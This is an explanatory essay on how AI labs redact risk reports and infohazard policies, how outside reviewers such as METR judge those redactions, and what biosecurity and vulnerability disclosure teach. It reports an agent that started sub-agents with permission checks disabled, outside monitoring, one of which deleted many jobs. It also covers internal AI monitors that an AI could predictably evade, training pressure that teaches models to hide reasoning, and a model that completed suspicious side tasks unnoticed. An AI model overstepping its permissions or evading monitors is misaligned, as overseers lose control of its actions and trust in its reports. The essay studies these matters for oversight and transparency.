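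The redaction marks in the August report are more informative. Anthropic uses AI models to check samples of the work that other models do inside the company, and it published the sampling rates, which range from every transcript in one category to 0.02% of general traffic. It also disclosed that this monitoring misses some activity in ways an AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary.

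This infohazard is unusual because Anthropic most wants to keep the information from a future AI model. The concern is plausible, since public text about evading Anthropic's monitors could easily end up in the next model's training data. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also asked several of its models to guess the most important weaknesses, and none of them mentioned these. This roughly tests whether an attacker would have learned the information anyway, a factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's model. The result isn't conclusive, because a model that planned to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

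Anthropic listed ten security measures that protect its model weights, such as requiring two people to approve access and limiting how much data can leave its systems. It removed caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers can still tell that the list makes more than half of the measures look simpler or stronger than they are. Knowing the number gives an attacker little help in deciding where to start, because there are 210 ways to choose six measures from ten. But the number doesn't show how serious the caveats are. They could concern anything from a brief delay to a whole group of unprotected machines.

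The number of redactions is also a poor guide to their importance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report on sabotage risk (METR, 2026). Five short redactions could remove the one fact on which the conclusion depends, or only names and prices.

### The incident missing from the August report

Readers know about the most important redaction in the August report partly because an AI model objected to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed it in the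 report.

The review began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". The model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data.

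The model also criticized Anthropic for redacting one incident in full. It considered this incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned (behave as intended). It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing in more detail the first two, about the reassuring passage and the training data. In the reply The Next Web reported, Anthropic did not explain why it had published no abstracted version of the incident.

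Suppose a model under test had copied files it had no permission to read. This example is invented, and nothing public suggests that the real incident was like this. In an abstracted version, Anthropic could leave out which files they were and how the model reached them, but still disclose what sort of rule the model broke, whether it tried to hide this, how staff found out and how long that took. Those facts would help a reader judge the model's behaviour without showing anyone how to repeat it.

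The conflict of interest weakens the reviewer's praise more than its complaint. Anthropic trained the reviewer and controlled its access, and the report was partly about how far to trust models like it, so its approval adds little. The complaint is more credible because Anthropic had no obvious interest in publishing it. But a model asked to look for excessive redaction may report it even when there is none. The reviewer may also have missed a good reason for secrecy, such as a promise to another company or a detail that an attacker could reconstruct from a summary.

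The "informative" incident might show a model behaving badly or a safeguard working unusually well. Either could have mattered to the conclusion, because the evidence was finely balanced. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" but maintained that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to the reviewing model, senior staff had argued on both sides.

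Embarrassment alone doesn't explain the redaction well, since Anthropic published several embarrassing incidents in the same report. In one of them, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover any of them. One deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. A company trying to avoid embarrassment would probably have left this out too. Embarrassment could still be the reason if the missing incident was much worse, a possibility thezvi raised.

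Thezvi described the incident as redacted "for now". Anthropic's next risk report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. If it includes the incident, readers can judge whether the delay was reasonable. The model's complaint will be more credible if the report omits the incident again without a fuller reason.

### Gaps that leave no mark

The most serious known gap in the February report, which was not a redaction, concerned Anthropic's classifiers, programs that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged.

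Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it acknowledged in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

The people who wrote the February report didn't know about the gap, so nobody had removed it from the text. A reader couldn't have found it by speculating about the redacted appendix. The 200 employees who can read a full report wouldn't necessarily have done better, since the gap wasn't mentioned in any version.

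A lab can also omit something on purpose. thezvi thought better of Anthropic after reading the August report, but only assuming that the company was not leaving out the worst without saying so. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

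An infohazard policy with no redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with several. A lab could keep its list of dangerous topics in a separate file and publish the main policy without redactions. Readers can check for this by looking for references to guidance, lists or forms that the lab hasn't published. If a policy requires staff to treat "sensitive topics" differently but never defines them, the definition is probably in another document.

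### What the law lets developers remove

Anthropic chose its own redaction rules, but governments have also begun to set some. None of the laws and codes below requires a lab to publish an infohazard policy. They apply to safety frameworks and reports about models, so they too are useful only for comparison.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Outsiders can't read the stored text, but an investigator could later compare it with the published version and see whether the developer was honest about its reason for the redaction.

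This duty to describe and justify redactions is firmer than Anthropic's aim of giving a brief reason. But Anthropic meets its SB 53 obligations in separate documents, so a reader can't assume that the redaction marks in its risk reports follow the Californian standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in June 2025 let developers redact to protect public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, and legally controlled information. State officials could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy while it deployed the model and for five years afterwards. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the final text may differ on these points.

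Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives much fuller versions.

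A redacted document gives the public more information than a summary, even if both leave out the same facts, because it shows where something is missing. A writer who summarises forty pages in five cuts most of the text for length, and a reader can't distinguish those cuts from the sensitive ones.

### A one-page policy, redacted

A lab could leave much of its infohazard policy unredacted. The table sorts each line of an invented one-page policy by whether the lab could publish, summarise or hide it.

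| Line | What staff read | Treatment | What outsiders read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authors send every paper, dataset and code release to the research director before publication. | Publish | The same |
| 2 | The director decides within ten working days, including on the director's own papers. | Publish | The same |
| 3 | The director may send a difficult case to a committee of three managers, which has no deadline. | Publish | The same |
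| 4 | An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the director. | Publish | The same |
| 5 | The director records the reasons for each decision and reconsiders withheld work after a year. | Publish | The same |
| 6 | Last year authors submitted 240 items. We released 231 whole, edited and released 6, and withheld 3. There were no appeals. | Publish | The same |
| 7 | Withhold any method that cuts training costs by more than 5%, unless another lab will probably find it within six months. | Summarise | We weigh the saving in training costs against how soon others would find the method. |
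| 8 | Withhold attacks on AI models until these four companies have fixed them: [names]. | Summarise | We withhold attacks on AI models until the affected companies have fixed them. |
| 9 | Always send papers on these nine topics to the committee: [list]. | Hide | [Nine topics removed for public safety. We last changed the list in March 2024.] |
| 10 | Reviewers can't yet check code in this shared folder: [name]. | Hide | [One weakness removed for security until we repair it.] |

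The first five lines cover roles, deadlines, appeals and records, and give an attacker or competitor almost nothing to use. The counts in line 6 are slightly more sensitive. Counts by topic might show which team found something, but a yearly total for the whole lab doesn't.

Line 7 needs more care because its exact threshold would help competitors. If the lab announced a new training method and then withheld the paper, competitors who knew the threshold could infer that the method saves more than 5% and is worth looking for. The summary describes what the reviewers consider but omits the number. The rule in line 8 is harmless, but the names in it could direct attackers to companies with unrepaired weaknesses.

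Lines 9 and 10 would show readers where to look for dangerous research or how to get around the review. The lab can still publish how many entries it removed, the reason, and the date of the last change. It should withhold line 10 only temporarily, since it can publish the weakness once it has fixed it.

The redacted version shows several defects. The director reviews their own papers and hears appeals against their own decisions. The absence of appeals may mean authors were content, or that they saw no point in appealing to the person who had made the decision. A difficult case could wait for the committee indefinitely. The date in line 9 shows that the list of dangerous topics is more than two years old, which is a long time in AI research. Outsiders could identify all of these defects without seeing any hazardous information, and the lab could fix most of them in an afternoon.

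Redaction hides other defects. The summary of line 7 sounds careful, but an outsider who read only the summary couldn't tell that the full rule judges each method separately. Suppose the lab publishes ten methods in a year, each of which cuts training costs by 4%. None reaches the threshold, but if the savings combine, a competitor that uses all ten pays about 66% of the original cost (0.96¹⁰).

Line 9 could hide a worse mistake. All nine topics might concern faster training and none biology, in which case a paper that would help someone make a pathogen would never have to go to the committee. The lab could reveal this mistake at little risk by describing the list more fully, for example as "nine topics, all in training methods". SB 53 requires this kind of description when a developer redacts a safety document.

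The redacted policy doesn't show whether authors follow line 1 either, but here the published counts allow a partial check. According to line 6, the lab released 237 items last year, whole or edited. If outsiders searched the lab's website, conference proceedings and code repositories and found 300 releases from that year, at least 63 would not have gone through that year's review. The director might have approved some of those the year before, which the lab could show by publishing the dates of its decisions.

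## What reviewers with access to unredacted text add

An external reviewer who reads unpublished material and reports publicly on it can find defects that redactions hide from everyone else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several such reviews since October 2025. They cover risk reports and similar assessments rather than infohazard policies, but someone checking a redacted infohazard policy would face much the same questions.

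### METR's four criteria

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions it planned for a 2025 report about its models. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged them by four criteria:

| Criterion | What METR considers |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information the company removed, and how much |
| Justification | Whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave publicly |
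| Balance | Whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency |
| Materiality | Whether the removed text matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report |

In the invented one-page policy, for example, the redaction covers only a list of nine topics. To judge whether it is justified, a reviewer would check that each topic could help someone do harm. If all nine topics concern training methods and none concern biology, the redaction removes too much, because a fuller description would have been safe. The redacted text is then also material to a judgement of the policy.

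A redaction can therefore be justified and still hide something important. METR words its materiality criterion a little narrowly, because removed text can also be the reason a reviewer agrees with a report. In practice, METR has applied the criterion to its whole assessment.

### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full draft, the proposed redactions and their replacement text.

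METR described the redactions as relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse or to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fell under one of these reasons and that the details would plausibly help competitors. It found the redactions justified on balance.

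METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which readers of the public version alone can't check.

The only change METR asked for was a summary of some important evidence that Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic's argument depended partly on Claude Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than the earlier Sonnet 3.7, and on the later Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. The redacted evidence supported both points. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the figures themselves private, and considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

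The summary tells readers what kind of evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic could have done something similar for the incident it redacted in August 2026, as its own model suggested. But METR couldn't directly verify the effective-compute estimates. It had seen a number that the public had not, but it still had to trust Anthropic, as the public did, that the number was correct.

Anthropic revised its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. In the post announcing the report, Anthropic's team largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, but did not endorse every concern. It chose to publish without waiting for everyone to agree.

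### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a separate sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same criteria to that report's five redactions, each of which Anthropic had marked with a footnote.

Anthropic labelled four of the five as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". Operational security protects a company's own systems and working methods, while "public safety" suggests only a danger to the public. A reviewer of an infohazard policy could similarly check whether a passage labelled as hazardous was merely valuable to competitors.

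METR also thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of the five passages with little downside, but it did not say which passage. It judged that fully disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR didn't check for omissions in the same way. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private correspondence, and METR didn't assess whether each piece of information it received this way should have been in the report. Some of it was clearly relevant. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse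 than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

METR included this in its review, so readers learned about it. Elsewhere, they learned only that a private answer had satisfied METR. For example, Anthropic had observed that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR originally objected that Anthropic should have investigated why. Anthropic then privately explained part of the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without publishing the explanation.

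Anthropic revised this report too, and METR reviewed both versions. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review of the revised version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see which weaknesses Anthropic corrected only after an outsider pointed them out.

### A disagreement over a survey

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

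METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any risky field of research.

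Anthropic had shared the survey questions with METR. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee could choose whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%. The survey's title named the danger level the company was trying to rule out. One heading mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged employees towards lower estimates.

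Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one participant had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

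An outsider could have criticised the small sample, and Anthropic had already disclosed the follow-up with five employees. METR needed access to discover the miscount and the survey's wording and available answers. None of these problems was in a redacted passage. The section contained no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, so a reviewer who checked only the redactions would have found nothing wrong.

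### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic could have blocked that critical review. It had the right to veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026 and to redact sensitive information from them. It used neither power in May. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 had been trained. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto might have attracted attention.

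Companies have generally chosen METR and agreed the terms with it. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have given it free access to models and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Donations fund its work, so it doesn't depend on company fees, but it could lose access if a company stopped cooperating.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, acknowledges this pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information could appear in the public report but couldn't veto the report itself. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits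 in response to their comments.

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it explicitly noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR itself decided what was important, though, and it acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction, because it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment.

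Any participant could also have left without public notice before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether another company did. An infohazard audit on these terms could have the same weakness, since the labs with the worst procedures would have the most reason to leave.

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to stronger terms for a different arrangement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

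Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic requires its six evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. They work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules reduce some conflicts of interest, but Reuters cited experts who were still concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review instead, and thezvi wrote that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one for the next risk report.

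Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Because terms can differ even between reviews for the same company, a reader should check them for each review.

### When the redactions cover most of the evidence

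METR's largest study of a single company shows that reviewers with access can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

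Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data. Another reviewer might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently, which outsiders cannot check.

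For example, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Readers who want to know whether the acceleration will continue therefore have to rely almost entirely on METR's opinion.

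ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions. He accepts that they made METR's work harder to check, but argues that the exact details of what was driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

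McCandlish was describing acceleration risk, which makes this the closest parallel in METR's reviews to an infohazard decision about research. It is only a parallel, because Anthropic was redacting an outside organisation's report, and McCandlish didn't mention the company's formal infohazard review. He gave the commercial and safety motives together. METR has read the removed passages and might be able to judge whether each would really help other developers, but everyone else has to take the explanation on trust.

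METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read the public and private versions of the August report and other internal data. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

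Readers of the public report couldn't have learned this from its redaction marks. METR's statement doesn't show that the redactions caused the understatement, which could also have come from how Anthropic interpreted its data. But outsiders learned from METR that the public text was too reassuring on an important question, even though they couldn't see most of the evidence.

The terms and results of METR's reviews have varied a good deal:

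| Work | What METR saw | What companies could do | What changed in METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Full and redacted reports, further documents, answers to questions | Review the text before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Full report and answers to questions | Redact or veto | One minor point reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions and other internal evidence | Redact or veto | No redactions |
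| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and information from four companies | Withhold or anonymise their information, or leave | Some supporting details removed |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Redact or veto | No redactions, minor rewording |
| Study of acceleration, November 2026 | Internal research data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the most useful evidence removed |

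The October 2026 review in the table was lightweight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they began it before Anthropic announced the stronger terms. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but the reviewers had seen much less than their colleagues saw for the November study. An absence of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been with its reviewer.

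### Questions that a lab has to answer

A reviewer can't examine a document without knowing that it exists. METR partly addresses this with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it asks a company to confirm. It used one with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, and a similar one for Anthropic's pilot report.

METR published the ten assumptions it put to Anthropic. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. Several were specific, including that the company had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and that METR could see the model's raw reasoning and not just a summary. A much broader one was that METR had received everything the company's researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

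A company can leave something out of a report without saying anything false, but if it confirms that it left out nothing essential, it makes a claim that an employee might know is wrong. METR therefore asked Anthropic to share the answers with its employees. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't read the answers, to see whether they gave the same account.

One of the answers turned out to be wrong. Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down the thoughts that monitors look for. METR had asked a precise question and then asked for the evidence behind the answer, which led Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

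The interviews provided much less assurance. METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew about a problem, a reviewer would have to interview about 22 of them, chosen at random, to have a 90% chance of reaching someone who knew. That person would still have to be willing to talk. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know what it asked but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

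### An audit of an infohazard policy

METR's methods could be adapted to an infohazard policy, though the reviewer would have to examine decisions as well as text. For example, the invented lab with the one-page policy decided last year to release 231 items whole, edit 6 and withhold 3.

The reviewer would begin with the full policy, its earlier versions, and any separate lists, forms or guidance that staff use. They would apply the four criteria to the redactions in the public version. They would then need the log of submissions, the papers as submitted, and the recorded reasons for each decision.

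Outsiders looking for work that was never submitted for review can compare the lab's counts only with its public releases. The reviewer could compile an independent list that also covers internal code and talks, to compare with the log. If the lab starts some projects in secret, as Conjecture's policy allows, the reviewer would also need a list of projects, since some may never have produced a paper.

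The reviewer could read all nine edited and withheld items, but would need to take a random sample of the 231 released in full. If ten of those 231 were released by mistake, a sample of 10 papers would miss all ten mistakes about 64% of the time, while a sample of 60 would miss them all about 5% of the time. If the reviewer read 60 and found no mistakes, the lab could fairly claim that it had wrongly released fewer than about ten. This assumes that the reviewer would recognise a mistake on reading it.

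To test that judgement, two outside experts could read each sampled paper and make their own decisions without knowing the lab's. If they often disagreed with each other, their disagreements with the lab would be weak evidence about its competence. If they agreed with each other but not with the lab, the reviewer should find out why. The experts should use only what the lab could have known at the time, because a paper that looks harmless today may have been hazardous two years ago.

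The same readers could check whether the lab withheld too much, by asking whether the three withheld papers still needed to be secret and whether another lab had since published the same results. They could also compare the recorded reasons with the private discussion at the time. If managers had mostly discussed losing a lead over competitors, the lab should not have recorded the decision as purely a matter of safety.

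The reviewer should choose whom to interview and speak to them without managers present. The interviewees should include authors whose papers the lab withheld, authors who have never submitted anything, the people who make the decisions, and former employees if their agreements allow it. Interviews matter most where a lab keeps few written reasons for its decisions. The reviewer could use an assurance checklist to ask the lab to confirm that no unwritten rule changes how staff apply the policy, that the log is complete, and that the lab has shown the reviewer every withheld project.

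Much of what the reviewer found could be published safely:

| Question | Evidence | What the reviewer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Are the redactions reasonable? | Full and public versions of the policy | A verdict on each redaction by the four criteria |
| Does all research reach the review? | The independent list and the log | The share of outputs missing from the log |
| Do outside experts reach the same decisions? | Sampled papers and their separate verdicts | How often they agreed with the lab and with each other |
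| Does the lab reconsider withheld work? | Dates and recorded reasons | How many reviews were overdue |
| Did the lab limit the audit? | The reviewer's requests and the lab's answers | Which kinds of material it refused to share |

Counts by topic need care here too, so the reviewer could combine counts from several years or several labs. The lab should be able to remove hazardous details from the audit, but the reviewer should be free to say whether any removal was material and whether they agreed with the reason.

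The audit would create a risk of leaks. By Conjecture's formula, six reviewers who are each 99% reliable have about a 94% chance of all keeping a secret, which falls to about 74% if each is 95% reliable. An outside organisation also has to protect its computers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, one involving a stolen key to public AI models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers don't need to take copies away if they can read the papers in the lab's offices on the lab's hardware, as METR's team at Anthropic can.

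Research that carries acceleration risk would be the hardest to audit. The people best able to judge a new training method could also use it, and they may work with competing labs. Clubic reported that Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits partly for this reason, although it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the case is strong enough. Even a reviewer with the broadest access Anthropic now offers might therefore be unable to read some of the papers most relevant to acceleration.

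METR doesn't appear to have done an audit like this. METR's *Updates*, which lists its publications up to 5 November 2026, includes reviews of risk reports and tests of models, but no review of an infohazard or publication policy. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, plans to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. METR's October terms allow it to publish findings about Anthropic's practices, so it could ask to examine the formal infohazard review that Olah mentioned in 2023.

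## What review in biology and computer security shows

Biologists and computer security researchers have argued about dangerous publications for longer than AI labs have. A US government board has judged individual biology papers and published its votes and reasons. Computer security researchers commonly set a date on which secrecy will end, so outsiders can check whether they kept to it.

### The bird-flu papers

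In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication.

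NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the board's reasoning. The papers contained an important warning that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had known until then. But the details might let someone make such a strain on purpose. The board therefore recommended publishing the warning and removing the details. Its advice wasn't binding, but according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both projects, agreed in December 2011, and the journals delayed publication.

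Health officials who monitor flu in birds and people might have needed the removed details, but nobody had a working system for sharing them only with those officials. In March 2012 the board was still calling for such a system and warned that it raised complex legal questions. Without one, redaction would have kept the details from the officials as well as from attackers.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to reconsider. It questioned the authors, consulted flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

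The two sides disagreed partly about the facts. The majority thought the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought some of Fouchier's airborne viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that his paper would help someone misuse them in the near term.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also said existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

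### How reliable was the board?

The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. By March the board was judging revised papers, and it had new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild. It had also become concerned that other countries would think the United States was hiding information they needed for public health. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought a better understanding of the health benefits had influenced the board. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered, because some of the data was unpublished and the security briefing was secret.

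The split vote is better evidence about reliability. Eighteen experts considered the same paper at the same meeting, and a third of them disagreed with the rest. If three of the eighteen, chosen at random, had made the decision instead and voted as they did on the full board, there would have been about a 25% chance of a majority against publishing Fouchier's paper. Any three would have approved Kawaoka's. When a lab announces only its committee's verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the case was easy or the outcome depended on which reviewers took part.

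The board's published reasons also let outsiders check parts of the argument. A virologist who reads Fouchier's paper can form an opinion on whether the airborne virus was as lethal as the original. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the paper had been withheld in 2012, so the board's record can't show which side was right about the overall balance of harm and benefit.

### Horsepox and the limits of US policy

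In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Critics said the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. The researchers hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and the journal's committee on dual-use research (research that people could use for good or harm) concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

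By then the journal could protect only the details. Evans had described the work to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and *Science* had reported it in 2017, so anyone interested already knew it could be done. For an idea hazard, a review just before publication may come too late. NSABB had already said in 2012 that institutions should identify such risks early in a project, well before there is a manuscript.

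In a policy issued on 29 March 2012, the US government tried to do this for research it funds. The White House science office issued a broader policy in May 2024, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to the current rules.

These policies rely heavily on funding conditions for enforcement. The horsepox team worked in Canada with money from a drug company, so the conditions on US federal grants didn't apply. AI companies largely pay for their own research, so a similar policy for AI would need another means of enforcement.

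### Secrecy with an end date

Security researchers usually report software flaws through a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer and says when the details will become public. The maintainer writes a fix and sends it to users. The finder then publishes how the flaw works so that others can test the fix and learn from the mistake.

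Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had let software makers choose the publication date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the flaw even if there was no fix. By July 2025 it had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them unfixed.

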